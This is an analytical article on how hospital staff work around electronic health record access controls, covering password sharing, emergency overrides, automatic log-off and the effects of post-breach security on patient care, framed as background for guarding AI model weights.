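# Clinician workarounds to health record access controls, emergency overrides, and what they imply for access to AI model weights

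## How hospitals control access to patient records

A patient record holds a person's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and clinical notes. Most hospitals now keep it in an electronic health record system, which staff can open from almost any workstation in the building. Access control is the rules and software that determine who may open which record. It must keep records private, including from hospital employees who have no part in the patient's care, but it must also let a doctor open a record within seconds when a patient collapses.

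Clinicians who find access controls too slow or too strict work around them. They share passwords, leave workstations logged in, and routinely use access functions that hospitals intended for emergencies. Researchers and public auditors have documented these habits through interviews, surveys and access logs. This evidence is also useful to companies that develop AI, which guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) because anyone who copies them can run the model. These companies may also need to give someone quick access to the weights in an urgent incident, and they cannot recall a stolen copy.

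### One shift, from account to access log

Before a resident (a doctor in specialist training) starts work on a cardiology ward, the hospital's IT department creates an account for her with a unique username. This lets the hospital trace what each user does and hold that user responsible for it, according to the *HIPAA Security Series* (2005), guidance from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) on the security rules for health data. A random username is harder for a hacker to guess than "jsmith", but it is also harder for the doctor to remember. Creating accounts and assigning, changing and withdrawing their permissions is called provisioning.

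When a clinician logs in, the software checks her username and password against the ones on file. This step, called authentication, establishes that she is who she claims to be. A password is something she knows. A hospital can also ask for something she has, such as a smart card, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. When CMS wrote its guidance, most organisations relied on passwords or cards, and many small practices used only a password or PIN.

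Once the resident has logged in, what she may see depends mainly on her role. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to a role, which is a job such as "doctor, cardiology", and then assigns people to it. The resident gains all of the role's permissions when she joins it and loses them when she leaves. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic records, Hystad (2014) traces the model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn and reports that most record systems use some form of it.

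Access based on role alone is too broad, since a cardiologist has no reason to read the chart of every heart patient in the hospital. Some systems therefore also check for a link between the doctor and the patient. Since 2001, Norway's national standard for electronic records has called for a strict form of this link, in which access should follow from a decision about the patient's care. In the standard's own example, which Hystad reproduces, a surgeon operates and enters a decision that the patient should return in a year. A different doctor does the check-up and opens the record by indicating that he is carrying out the one-year follow-up. The system registers both the access and the task that justified it.

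When our resident logs in, she starts a session that lasts until she is logged out. During the session, the system treats whoever is at the keyboard as her, so if she walks off to see a patient, the next person to use the computer acts under her name. Automatic log-off is meant to prevent this by ending the session after a set time without activity or when the user walks away.

The system also keeps an access log, a record of who opened what and when. The log doesn't block access, but a privacy officer can use it later to check whether each access was justified, which is known as after-the-event review. This review works only if the earlier steps worked, because a log entry under the resident's username is evidence about the resident only if nobody else used her username or her open session.

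### Why fixed roles fit hospital work badly

In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues drew on interviews and observations with hundreds of medical workers and 19 security experts, IT staff and information officers. They also shadowed clinicians. They write of provisioning: "On paper, it's easy; in reality, it's not."

Residents are the clearest example. They change service every 30 days during their training, so a hospital that limits each of them to one service has to reconfigure each account about twelve times a year. For 200 residents, that is about 2,400 changes a year, not counting changes for nurses and senior doctors. Even if the hospital made every change on time, residents would sometimes lose access to records they still needed. For example, a resident moves from cardiology to the kidney ward on day 31 and loses her access to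 cardiology records. On day 33, a cardiologist calls to ask about a patient the resident treated last week, and she can no longer open the chart, even though her knowledge of the patient is still relevant.

Other staff hold several roles at once. Koppel and colleagues describe an infectious disease physician who also sits on the committee that oversees medication errors, and who therefore needs access to the pharmacy system and the nurses' medication records as well as his own patients' charts. A chief medical information officer may need every record in the hospital. Some clinicians move between hospitals that share one record system and do a different job in each, and nurses at some hospitals log in sometimes as nurses and sometimes as doctors. The study was qualitative and does not report how common these situations are, but it shows that they arise from the ordinary organisation of hospital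 work, so a rule that handled only emergencies would miss them.

The same mismatch occurs elsewhere. In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) studied 52 participants in four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and judged current access control practice "dysfunctional at best". Hospitals can tolerate less delay than banks or software firms because a doctor often cannot wait until Monday for permission.

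Administrators can respond by giving roles wide access. Norway's health supervision authority, which inspected the Bergen hospital trust in 2008 together with the data protection authority, found that staff received wide access so that they would not have to use exception functions, and that this access had no time limit once contact with the patient ended. Security specialists call such always-on permission standing access. Hystad also reports a survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital by Økland and colleagues, in which 51.9% agreed fully or partly that they could open records of patients for whom they had no responsibility. Only 14.9% agreed that their access was too wide. Many staff with more access than they needed evidently did not see it as excessive, so clinicians' own opinion is a weak guide to how much access a role should have.

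### What US law requires

In the United States, the main legal duties come from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the rule's text in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), requires hospitals to ensure both confidentiality, meaning that information does not reach unauthorised people, and availability, meaning that an authorised person can use it on demand.

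These general duties come with more detailed "implementation specifications", each labelled "required" or "addressable". A hospital must implement a required specification. For an addressable one, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting, and implement it if so. If not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable and appropriate. Addressable specifications are therefore not optional, but the hospital has considerable discretion and may weigh cost, size and technical capability. A proposed rule would end the distinction by making every specification mandatory, with final action projected for July 2027 according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

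The provisions that touch the resident's shift are these, with the technical ones as they stood in July 2026 in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*:

| Part of the shift | Provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Her own username | Unique user identification | Required |
| Reaching records in an emergency | Emergency access procedure | Required |
| Session that ends after inactivity | Automatic logoff | Addressable |
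| Granting and changing her permissions | Access establishment and modification | Addressable |
| Proof of identity at login | Person or entity authentication | Binding standard with no separate specifications |
| Access log | Audit controls | Binding standard with no separate specifications |
| Regular review of the log | Information system activity review | Required |

The rule requires hospitals to review their logs "regularly", but CMS notes that it doesn't specify which data the logs must capture or how often hospitals must review them. The emergency provision requires procedures for obtaining necessary records "during an emergency", and CMS leaves each hospital to determine which situations count. The example in the CMS guidance is a disaster that knocks out the electrical power, not a patient in cardiac arrest whose chart is locked. A hospital could plausibly satisfy the provision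 with a written plan for system failures, so the law by itself does not explain why so many record systems have a button that opens a locked chart.

### Workarounds, and two things called "break the glass"

When rules do not fit the work, staff use workarounds, which bypass a control to get the work done, without intent to harm. Koppel and colleagues found emergency room supply rooms with the lock code written on the door, because no one wanted a forgotten code to keep a clinician from emergency supplies. These rooms would still have passed an inspection that only checked whether locks were installed. Koppel and colleagues report that such workarounds are the norm, often go unnoticed, and in many places are taught to new staff as correct practice. Their claim rests on fieldwork, not a count, so it is better evidence of how workarounds arise than of how common they are.

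An emergency override is a sanctioned way for a user to open a blocked record at once and account for the access afterwards, instead of getting permission in advance. The user usually sees a warning and must give a reason before the record opens, either by choosing from a menu or by typing a line of text. Hospitals call this "break the glass", after the pane in front of a fire alarm, which anyone can break but which stays visibly broken.

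"Break the glass" can also refer to a prompt on charts the hospital has marked for extra security, which the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, describes in *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* Anyone outside the patient's care team must authenticate again and enter a specific reason before the chart opens, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. Hospitals typically mark the records of employees and their families, because colleagues might be curious about them. The prompt may appear even when there is no emergency, such as when a physiotherapist treats a nurse from the next ward for a sore shoulder.

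The AMA argues that HIPAA's privacy rule does not require hospitals to put this prompt on every employee's chart. It would prefer that hospitals turn the prompt on only for employees who ask for it, because it says the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The AMA represents physicians, who have to click through the prompt, and it does not measure the time lost, but its legal argument does not depend on that measurement.

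An emergency override and a privacy prompt can look almost identical on screen, but they serve opposite purposes. The override lets a clinician open a record that the normal rules would block, while the prompt slows down people who might otherwise open a record without thinking. A thousand uses of the override in a month would suggest that roles are too narrow or that staff are misusing the function, but a thousand uses of the privacy prompt may mean only that many hospital employees fell ill. It is easy to pool the two, which makes the resulting statistics hard to interpret. HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), part of a functional model from the body that writes data standards for health software, specifies a single type of log event for break-the-glass access, "both routine and exceptional". It requires the log to capture the rationale, the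 time, the place and, where known, the user. The rationale may be the only field a reviewer can use to distinguish the two kinds of access.

Some Norwegian hospitals also distinguish between two kinds of override. Hystad describes a record system with a "green light" function for legitimate everyday access that the rules did not provide for, and a "blue light" function for emergencies. The hospital must follow up each use of the blue light function as a deviation.

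### A record opened wrongly, a record closed when needed

Any access rule can fail by letting someone read a record without good reason or by keeping it from someone who needs it. In most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling or nuclear plant control, designers choose to refuse access when in doubt. Hystad, following the computer scientist Lillian Røstad, observes that health care does the opposite and allows access when in doubt. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, argues that care processes are too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them, and that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy.

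Access controls can block staff who need a record and admit staff who don't, and both failures occur in the same workforce. Andresen and Aasland (2008), as reported by Hystad, surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Of these, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from carrying out tasks, and 17.6% admitted having read patient records at least once without a professional reason. These percentages don't show how the two problems compare in size, because someone who snooped once counts the same as someone who snoops weekly, and people have reason to under-report their own snooping. Asking about colleagues can instead overstate the problem. In a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 interviewees said that colleagues read records improperly, but many of them could have had the same notorious case in mind.

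Access controls can also keep staff from using records they are permitted to open. In a survey by Faxvaag and colleagues, 37% of 206 hospital staff said access control led them to postpone work, and 25% said they did not check the patient's record before giving care. The survey did not establish why, though staff complained that logging in took too long. A slow login can keep a nurse with a patient waiting from using the record, just as a refused login would.

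Access rules can harm patient care by being too loose as well as too tight. In a 2008 survey by Norway's data protection authority, 17% of respondents had "no trust" that hospital employees refrain from looking at personal information without good reason, and patients who fear misuse may hold back facts that a doctor needs. When a rule wrongly blocks a chart, the clinician notices immediately and will complain. Improper access is harder to detect, because a chart opened out of curiosity looks in the log much like one opened for treatment, and the patient may never learn of it. Hospital managers therefore hear far more about rules that are too tight than about rules that are too loose. An emergency override lets almost anyone open a chart by typing a reason, which leaves improper access for whoever reads the log to catch.

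## Shared passwords and borrowed logins

When one person logs in with another's username, password or card, the access log records the wrong name. The software cannot detect this because the credentials are correct. Someone who reads the log later may see a senior doctor's name beside work that a student did.

### From a missing account to a wrong name

Password sharing often starts with a delay in access. A medical student arrives on a ward before the IT department has created her account, or her account opens charts but cannot order a blood test. A colleague tells her his password, and she gets the work done with his permissions. The log records every chart she opens and every order she places as his. Because his login lets her do what she needs, the IT department gets no sign that it was too slow to set up her access, and the next student has the same problem.

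*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) describes the conditions behind password sharing in Israel. Students on clinical rotations there may change department as often as every week, but registration for an account is strict and slow. Understaffing adds to the problem, especially at night, when doctors hand administrative tasks to students and interns whose accounts don't permit those tasks.

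Trainees elsewhere report similar obstacles. *Using Real Electronic Health Records in Undergraduate Education* (2025) describes a roundtable on teaching with live records, where participants said that students did not have logins when their placements began. *You're actually part of the team* (2023) quotes a final-year student, working as an assistant to junior doctors, who complained of record access "which never got fixed" and slowed the whole team down. A junior doctor in *Exploring the views of Singapore junior doctors on medical curricula* (2023) recalled a student account that could not order medication or open the notes needed for a referral letter. These accounts show the pressure to borrow a login, but not how often trainees did so.

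A missing account and an account with too few permissions also need different remedies. Even if the IT department had the student's account ready on her first morning, she would still need a doctor's login for any task a doctor gave her that her role didn't allow.

### How many staff have received a colleague's login

Hassidim and colleagues tried to measure the practice with an anonymous, four-question online survey in Hebrew. They sent the link to healthcare staff they worked with, posted it in Facebook groups for medical and paramedical staff, and kept the survey open from January 2014 to early January 2015. They estimated that about 2,500 people saw the link. Of these, 300 opened the survey and 299 answered the first question, a response rate of about 12%.

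The researchers expected people to feel accused if asked whether they had ever shared their own login, so they asked instead whether anyone had ever shared a login with them. Of the 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents and 38 of the 66 nurses. Only 171 people said how many logins colleagues had given them. Their answers ranged from 1 to 25 and averaged 4.75.

The abstract gives that average as 4.75 "episodes", while the results section gives it as 4.75 sets of credentials per person. The results section is probably right, since it also reports a total of 814 credentials across all answers. A student can use one borrowed password for a single order or for a month of night shifts, so the survey does not show how often staff worked under someone else's name.

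The survey also asked why people had needed a colleague's login. Two of the reasons separated the professions clearly:

| Group | No account of their own, though the job required one | Same reason, all other participants | Permissions too narrow for the job | Same reason, all other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| Interns | 83% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Nurses | 10% | 61% | 15% | 45% |

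All of these differences were statistically significant, but it is unclear which group the percentages are based on. The reported tests imply between 274 and 280 people in each comparison, more than the 220 who had received a login, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The 73.6% figure is much weaker than it looks. People interested in privacy, or with a story to tell about passwords, were more likely to click the link, as the authors acknowledge. If none of the other 2,200 people who saw the survey had ever received someone else's login, the share among everyone who saw it would be about 9%. That is an extreme assumption, but the data cannot rule it out. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior doctor who borrowed a password once as an intern counts the same as someone who borrowed one yesterday.

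The result for residents has a further problem. Hassidim and colleagues say in one passage that they asked which role participants held when they received the login, and in another that the survey did not record career stage at the time. If some participants ticked "resident" because that was when they borrowed a password, the wording of the question partly produced the score of 45 out of 45. Participants could also tick several jobs, so Hassidim and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 152 people who ticked only one. Of these, 110 (72%) had received a login, almost the same share as in the full sample. Residents, interns and students still received more logins than the rest.

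The survey provides even less information about lenders. Its answers would look the same whether one registrar lent a login to a whole cohort of students or each student had a different lender. The pattern of reasons survives these objections. Self-selection could easily inflate the overall figure, but to produce the table above it would have to attract students without accounts and nurses with accounts, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

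### Why nurses borrowed less

Nurses borrow logins less often than students do, although both have limited clinical privileges. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that the law explains the difference. Israeli regulations allow physicians to perform any medical activity, but nurses may perform only those specifically approved for them. A hospital can match permissions to a defined list of duties much more easily than to a job with no fixed limits.

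The list also protects nurses when something unplanned happens, because a nurse can pass a task outside her scope to a physician. The physician in charge often has nobody to pass it to, and an intern on call at night who lacks the right permission may see a colleague's password as the only way to finish the task.

The survey had no question that could test this explanation. The explanation accounts well for the nurses' low score on narrow permissions, but their low score on missing accounts may simply reflect how often they need access set up. A nurse who stays on one ward for years needs this done once, while a student who rotates every week needs it repeatedly. Still, more than half of the nurses surveyed had received someone else's login.

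### What fieldworkers saw

Surveys depend on what people will admit, but a visitor to a ward can look for passwords on the walls. Koppel and colleagues interviewed medical staff at work, mostly face to face, using a loosely structured list of questions. They followed up with some by phone or email and gathered reports from medical discussion lists. The same team argues in *Ethnography of Computer Security Evasions in Healthcare Settings* (Blythe, Koppel and colleagues, 2014) that analysing computer rules cannot reveal these workarounds without interviews and observation. A borrowed login, for example, looks like ordinary work in the log.

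The team found written passwords in "hospital after hospital and clinic after clinic". Sticky notes had piled up on medical devices and in rooms where staff prepare medication. In some places an entire unit shared one password for a device and had taped it to the device, so the device's log could identify the unit at best. One health software vendor handed out stickers for staff to write their username and password on and post on the monitor. A newspaper found that a discarded computer from one practice still held a document listing employees' passwords, with a shortcut on the desktop.

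Some of this sharing was not caused by missing accounts, so creating accounts faster would not have stopped it. Koppel and colleagues report that some clinicians shared passwords to read the same patients' charts, even though they might each have had access already. Password rules also contributed. A medical informatics officer complained that routine expiry "forces everyone to write down their password". Another physician described colleagues who visit a hospital once a month, find their password has expired, and can spend as long with the help desk as with their patients.

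Where staff teach sharing logins as correct practice, a student who learns the ward's shared password on her first day has no reason to consider it a breach.

As with their other findings, Koppel and colleagues give no counts. They do not say how many wards they visited or how many had passwords on display, so "hospital after hospital" could describe most of the sites or a memorable minority. They were also looking for evasions, and a taped-up password is easier to notice than a ward where everyone uses their own password.

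A Dutch study shows that fieldwork can also underestimate login sharing. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed 17 people and observed six at one hospital that had introduced a new record system two years earlier. They never saw anyone share a login, and most interviewees denied doing it, but five members of the team that supported the record system said it happened. One physician, without admitting to it, described how it would come about. A busy doctor gets a phone call asking whether a patient may have a certain medicine, and answers, "Just fix it, I'm busy".

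The observations lasted less than seven hours in total and covered four physicians and two support staff, but no nurses or students. People are unlikely to read out a password when they know a researcher is watching. The denials are also weak evidence, since the hospital's policy clearly prohibited sharing, and Boonstra and colleagues suspect that physicians were reluctant to admit it. The support staff had less to lose by speaking, so their accounts are better evidence, but they could not say how often sharing happened.

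### Evidence since 2024

More recent studies mostly confirm that the practice continues. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* (Lee, 2026) analyses a survey conducted at one national hospital in South Korea from July to September 2024. Of 217 staff invited, 213 took part, so self-selection is much less of a problem than in the Israeli survey. One item covered sharing IDs and passwords for the medical information system with colleagues, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning better practice. Lee sorted the staff into three groups by their answers to 11 items. The lowest group (35 people, 16.4%) averaged 3.08 on password sharing, close to neutral.

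That score doesn't show how many people shared accounts or how often, because the item had no time period and an average near the middle could come from 35 people who were all unsure or from a mix of people who often share and people who never do. When Lee repeated the analysis on resampled data, the lowest group's particular weaknesses, including account sharing, did not appear consistently. Occupation was not associated with group membership, but this does not contradict the Israeli finding about nurses, since the groups reflect privacy practice as a whole.

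Imprivata's *The Hidden Security Risk Undermining Healthcare Efficiency* reports a much larger figure, with 79% of staff admitting to sharing credentials. Imprivata sells login products to hospitals, and the page gives no sample or question wording, so the figure's closeness to the Israeli 73.6% is no reason to trust either one more.

Evidence from Scandinavia shows where staff share passwords, but not how often. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (2025) describes earlier research by Hedström and colleagues in two small Swedish county hospitals, where caregivers stuck passwords above their computers and someone had written one on the wall of a consultation room. In Norway, auditors found that staff lent passwords in two of four hospital trusts. These findings don't replace the Israeli survey, and nobody can yet say with confidence what share of hospital staff use a colleague's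 login in a given month.

### What a wrong name in the log can cost

Suppose the student with the borrowed password looks up a neighbour's chart out of curiosity. If the neighbour is a patient of the colleague who lent the password, the entry looks like routine care and no reviewer will query it. If not, the privacy officer will question the colleague, who must either take the blame or admit to lending the password. Hassidim and colleagues note that lending a password breaks security rules and can in some cases be a felony, and that staff who fail to report it may also be liable. Both people therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

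The lender also loses control over how the login is used. A physician in the Dutch study pointed out that nobody can know whether a colleague will use the details again. A support worker at the same hospital worried more about patients, and gave the hypothetical case of someone with too little knowledge ordering a drug in a doctor's name for a patient who is allergic to it. Role permissions help prevent people from doing things they aren't competent to do, and a borrowed login bypasses that safeguard.

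Shared logins can also make the medical record inaccurate. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital between January and April 2024 about how nursing records are distorted. They list account misuse as a form of inaccuracy, alongside wrong entries and fabrication. Even an entry that describes the care correctly can mislead if it carries the wrong name, because a nurse with a question about it will ask someone who was not there.

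Koppel and colleagues briefly mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. They do not name the case, but the description resembles that of Rachael Rapraeger, a radiology technician at Perry Hospital in the US state of Georgia. Prosecutors said that between January 2009 and April 2010 she entered nearly 1,300 negative mammogram results that no radiologist had reviewed (Associated Press, April 2014). She used doctors' computer logins to do it (Associated Press, May 2014). Ten of the mammograms were in fact positive. Two of the ten women later died, according to CNN's *Hospital technician who faked mammogram results sentenced to prison time* (2014), although the Associated Press could not establish whether cancer was the cause.

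Rapraeger's lawyer said that she was overwhelmed and entered negative results when she fell behind. The deception lasted more than a year, and evidence from outside the login system apparently ended it. AuntMinnie's *Ga. technologist gets jail time for entering false mammo records* reports that a quality check of mammograms in April 2010 found a discrepancy. Jezebel's *Hospital Technician Faked Over 1,200 Breast Cancer Mammograms*, a weaker source, adds that managers then noticed that a radiologist had been out of the office on many of the days when he had supposedly signed off results. Rapraeger pleaded guilty to computer forgery and reckless conduct, and received about six months in a detention centre and ten years' probation.

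This case is unusual for a workaround because she invented results instead of getting past a control to do her job. It is unclear from the news reports whether the doctors had lent her their logins or she had taken them without their knowledge. The case is therefore not evidence that ordinary lending kills patients, but it does show how much authority a doctor's login carries. Nobody had reason to doubt a normal result under a radiologist's name, and the hospital had to compare the entries with other information to find out that he had not written them.

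### Whether cards and fingerprints would help

Hassidim and colleagues warn that a hospital that responds to password sharing by switching to smart cards or fingerprint readers could make matters worse. Staff can leave a card for a colleague as easily as they can tell her a password. A fingerprint is harder to lend, but staff who cannot get past the reader may give up on the electronic record and write on paper, where information can go missing. Hassidim and colleagues would rather let each user take full permissions for a single action, with a senior colleague informed.

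They offer no data for the warning, but other fieldwork makes it plausible. The study of the Dutch hospital describes no such readers, yet paper notes were already the most commonly mentioned workaround there, coming up in twelve interviews. Koppel and colleagues describe a large city hospital where death certificates required a doctor's digital thumbprint as proof of who had signed, but the reader recognised only one doctor's thumbs. He signed every certificate, so those for other doctors' patients carried the wrong name.

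Cards are still better than passwords, and the warning goes too far if it means otherwise. A doctor who lends his card cannot use it until he gets it back, so he has a reason to ask for it. A shared password works for the borrower until somebody changes it, and the borrower can pass it on. Cards should therefore shorten the loan even where they do not prevent it, although none of these studies measured the effect. Neither a card nor a fingerprint helps when the owner logs in properly and then walks away from the screen.

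## Open sessions and automatic log-off

An open session can put the wrong name in the access log, just as a borrowed password does. Koppel and colleagues report that some medical security officers use the term "de-authentication problem" for the task of ending a session when its user leaves. Login software checks who a person is when she arrives but gets no comparable signal when she leaves, so automatic log-off has to infer her departure from something else.

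### How sessions end, and how staff kept them open

An inactivity timer ends the session when nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for a set number of minutes. A proximity sensor detects whether someone is standing at the computer, and the software ends the session a set time after that person moves away. Either method can end a session that the user still needs. A timer may log out a doctor who is reading a long report without scrolling, and a sensor may log out a nurse who has stepped aside to take a patient's blood pressure.

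Hospitals often put computers on trolleys so that nurses can push them from bed to bed. *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital that fitted proximity sensors to these trolleys because clinicians were leaving sessions open. The clinicians often had to step away to examine a patient, read a device, find a document or speak to a colleague. Smith (2016) adds, in slides for a security research meeting, that the computers also logged people out when they merely turned away or when a sensor pointed in the wrong direction. The clinicians kept their sessions open by putting upside-down styrofoam cups over the sensors.

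The ward ended up less secure than before. Smith and colleagues point out that the cups over the sensors postponed log-off indefinitely, and that an administrator who never saw them might never find out. They use the term "uncanny descent" for this pattern, in which a stricter software setting weakens security on the ward. At another hospital, medical teams expected their most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Any keystroke resets the timer, so this prevents log-off and leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

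Both stories come from the same group of researchers. Koppel and colleagues present them as findings they had already reported, each from one hospital. Smith and colleagues cite no outside source for the cups and say such examples came from interviews with people who wanted to remain anonymous.

Heckle's article *Security Dilemma* (2011) gives other examples from clinicians at work. According to Koppel and colleagues, she saw clinicians offer a logged-in session to the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. IT staff had added an easy key sequence for logging out but had not set it up on every machine, so clinicians who tried to log out sometimes stayed logged in. To avoid logging out, nurses hid their computer trolleys, covered them with sweaters or large signs bearing their names, or lowered the laptop screens. A sign doesn't prevent a visitor from using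 the open session, though it may deter considerate colleagues.

Heckle concluded that clinicians decide every day, without thinking about it, whether to comply with a security measure or accept some insecurity. One clinical user told her that only someone who knew the record system well could understand anything on it. A user who believes that will see little danger in leaving a screen unattended.

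Some sessions stay open for reasons unrelated to the trouble of logging in. At one hospital, operating theatre staff need to know to the minute when a patient arrives, but the computer is in the preparation area, two minutes away. On paper, nurses wrote down the current time plus two minutes before setting off with the patient. The electronic record does not accept a future time, so nurses now leave themselves logged in, turn off the monitor, take the patient down the hall, and come back to enter the time. Letting nurses enter a time two minutes ahead would remove this reason for staying logged in, whereas a faster login would not.

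### What a short timer costs

A physician complained to Koppel and colleagues about a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes. Logging back in took one minute, and he estimated that he spent almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day logging in. That works out to about 90 logins, or roughly one every nine minutes.

The estimate is high but possible. The timer forces a new login only after five idle minutes, and each login takes a minute, so the physician could have to log in at most once every six minutes, or 140 times in 14 hours. If the timer caused all 90 logins, he left the system idle for at least 450 minutes, more than half of his day, mostly in breaks of a little over five minutes. A doctor who alternates between patients and dictation might work like that. The physician may also have counted logins that the timer did not cause, such as those at a second workstation.

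The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any timer. If T is the length of the timer and L is the time a login takes, forced logins can use up at most L / (T + L) of the working day. For a 14-hour day, the ceiling in minutes is:

| Timer | Login takes 60 seconds | Login takes 30 seconds | Login takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 280 | 168 | 65 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 76 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 40 | 14 |
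| 15 minutes | 53 | 27 | 9 |

Doubling the timer from five to ten minutes lowers the ceiling from 140 minutes to 76, and so does halving the login time from 60 seconds to 30. Only the longer timer leaves abandoned sessions open for longer, so hospitals should try to speed up login before they lengthen the timer.

Actual losses will be lower than the ceiling and depend on how long clinicians are away. A seven-minute timer would remove most of a doctor's forced logins if most of his breaks last six minutes, but if they last twenty, hardly any timer a security officer would accept could help him. Clinicians can also avoid logins by not using the computer. Smith and colleagues cite Heckle's finding that clinicians used the telephone instead of an online service because it did not require a password.

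### Orders for the wrong patient, and a nurse locked out

An open session can harm patients as well as their privacy. Koppel and colleagues cite a 2005 article in the medical journal JAMA, by Koppel and others, which documented physicians ordering medication for the wrong patient because someone had left a computer on. A doctor sits down at a screen that already shows a chart, assumes it is his own patient's, and enters an order. The order goes to the patient whose chart was open, and if a colleague had left the session running, the log attributes the order to that colleague.

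Koppel and colleagues give no rate for these errors. Automatic log-off can prevent only some of them, since a five-minute timer makes no difference if the next doctor sits down after two minutes.

Strict session rules can also interfere with care. A nurse described a record system that refused to log users in if they already had a session open elsewhere, and gave no useful indication of where. Colleagues often called nurses away from their trolleys unexpectedly. A nurse might then wash and gown for surgery, try to log in, and find that she still had a session open on a trolley. She had to take off the gown or shout to a colleague in the non-sterile area to stop work and log her out.

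Koppel and colleagues use this case to argue for automatic log-off. With a working timer, the forgotten session might have closed before the nurse reached surgery. The hospital enforced a limit of one session per user without the automatic log-off that would have made the limit tolerable.

Logging out can itself be risky. One record system did not let doctors end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner for any patient covered by the protocol, even if the patient was already taking one. Doctors ordered the second dose, logged out, then logged in again to cancel it. The second dose could kill a patient who received it, so a doctor who understood the danger had a good reason to leave the session open.

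### Heart attack care after a data breach

These cases do not show whether tighter security affects patients across many hospitals. One group of researchers tried to measure this by studying hospitals after data breaches, when they usually tighten their controls. US hospitals must report breaches to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which may investigate and oversee corrective action. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) describes changes that may follow, such as stronger authentication, longer passwords and quicker log-off for idle computers.

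Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), in *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, combined HHS's breach database with Medicare's quality data for 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Of these hospitals, 311 had a breach, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates, study finds*. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in care at breached hospitals after the breach and subtracts the change at other hospitals over the same years. The result is the estimated effect, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the breach.

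Choi and colleagues report that in the three years after a breach, the time from a patient's arrival to an electrocardiogram (ECG) rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. That delay is large, since guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days also rose, by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 additional deaths per 10,000 patients.

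An earlier working paper, Choi and Johnson (2019), in *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?*, gives the death rate year by year for 2,619 hospitals between 2011 and 2015. Each estimate is relative to the year before the breach:

| Time from breach | Change in 30-day death rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | −0.13 | −0.60 to 0.35 |
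| 3 years before | 0.02 | −0.29 to 0.33 |
| 2 years before | −0.09 | −0.30 to 0.11 |
| Year of the breach | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| 1 year after | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.58 |
| 2 years after | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 3 years after | 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.71 |
| 4 years after | 0.21 | −0.24 to 0.66 |

The estimates before the breach are close to zero, which supports the assumption of a shared trend. Heart attack mortality rose by 0.34 to 0.45 percentage points afterwards, which is about as large as one year's normal improvement in survival. This equals 3.4 to 4.5 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The working paper's discussion section gives 34 to 45, which is ten times too many.

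The effect may also have been shorter than it looks in the table. Medicare's death rates are averages over 36 months, so a rise of about one percentage point in a single year would appear as roughly a third of a point in each of three years, which is close to the pattern here. Choi and Johnson suspect that the true effect lasted less than two years.

There are several reasons for caution. Breached hospitals had almost twice as many beds on average as the others, and about 40% of their observations came from major teaching hospitals, compared with 9% in the comparison group. The method removes fixed differences between hospitals, but not differences that emerged at about the time of the breach. Medicare also publishes death rates for heart failure and pneumonia, and Choi and Johnson had a sensible reason to choose heart attacks, because minutes matter most for them. But they report that a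 preliminary analysis had already shown a correlation with breaches, and choosing an outcome after seeing such a correlation makes a chance finding more likely.

The weakest part of the evidence is the link between the security measures and the deaths. Johnson argues that the effect's long duration suggests it came from the measures hospitals took after the breach rather than from the breach itself. This is reasonable, because a stolen laptop is unlikely to delay an ECG. But he cautioned that the researchers could not determine exactly what caused the change or which measures were responsible. Choi and Johnson's other explanation is that repairing a breach diverts money and attention from patient care. They put the cost of a typical breach affecting 500 patients at about $200,000. They also found no significant difference between large and small breaches, although one might expect a large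 breach to lead to more drastic measures.

Slower logins could explain part of the delay. They would explain all 2.7 minutes only if staff lost as much time as almost three of the dictation physician's logins took between a patient's arrival and the ECG. The study is a good reason for hospitals to time their logins before and after tightening security, but they cannot use it to estimate how many deaths a shorter timer would cause.

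Johnson suggests that security measures may need a "break glass" function for emergencies. An emergency override that opens a blocked chart would not solve this problem, because a clinician normally has to log in before using it.

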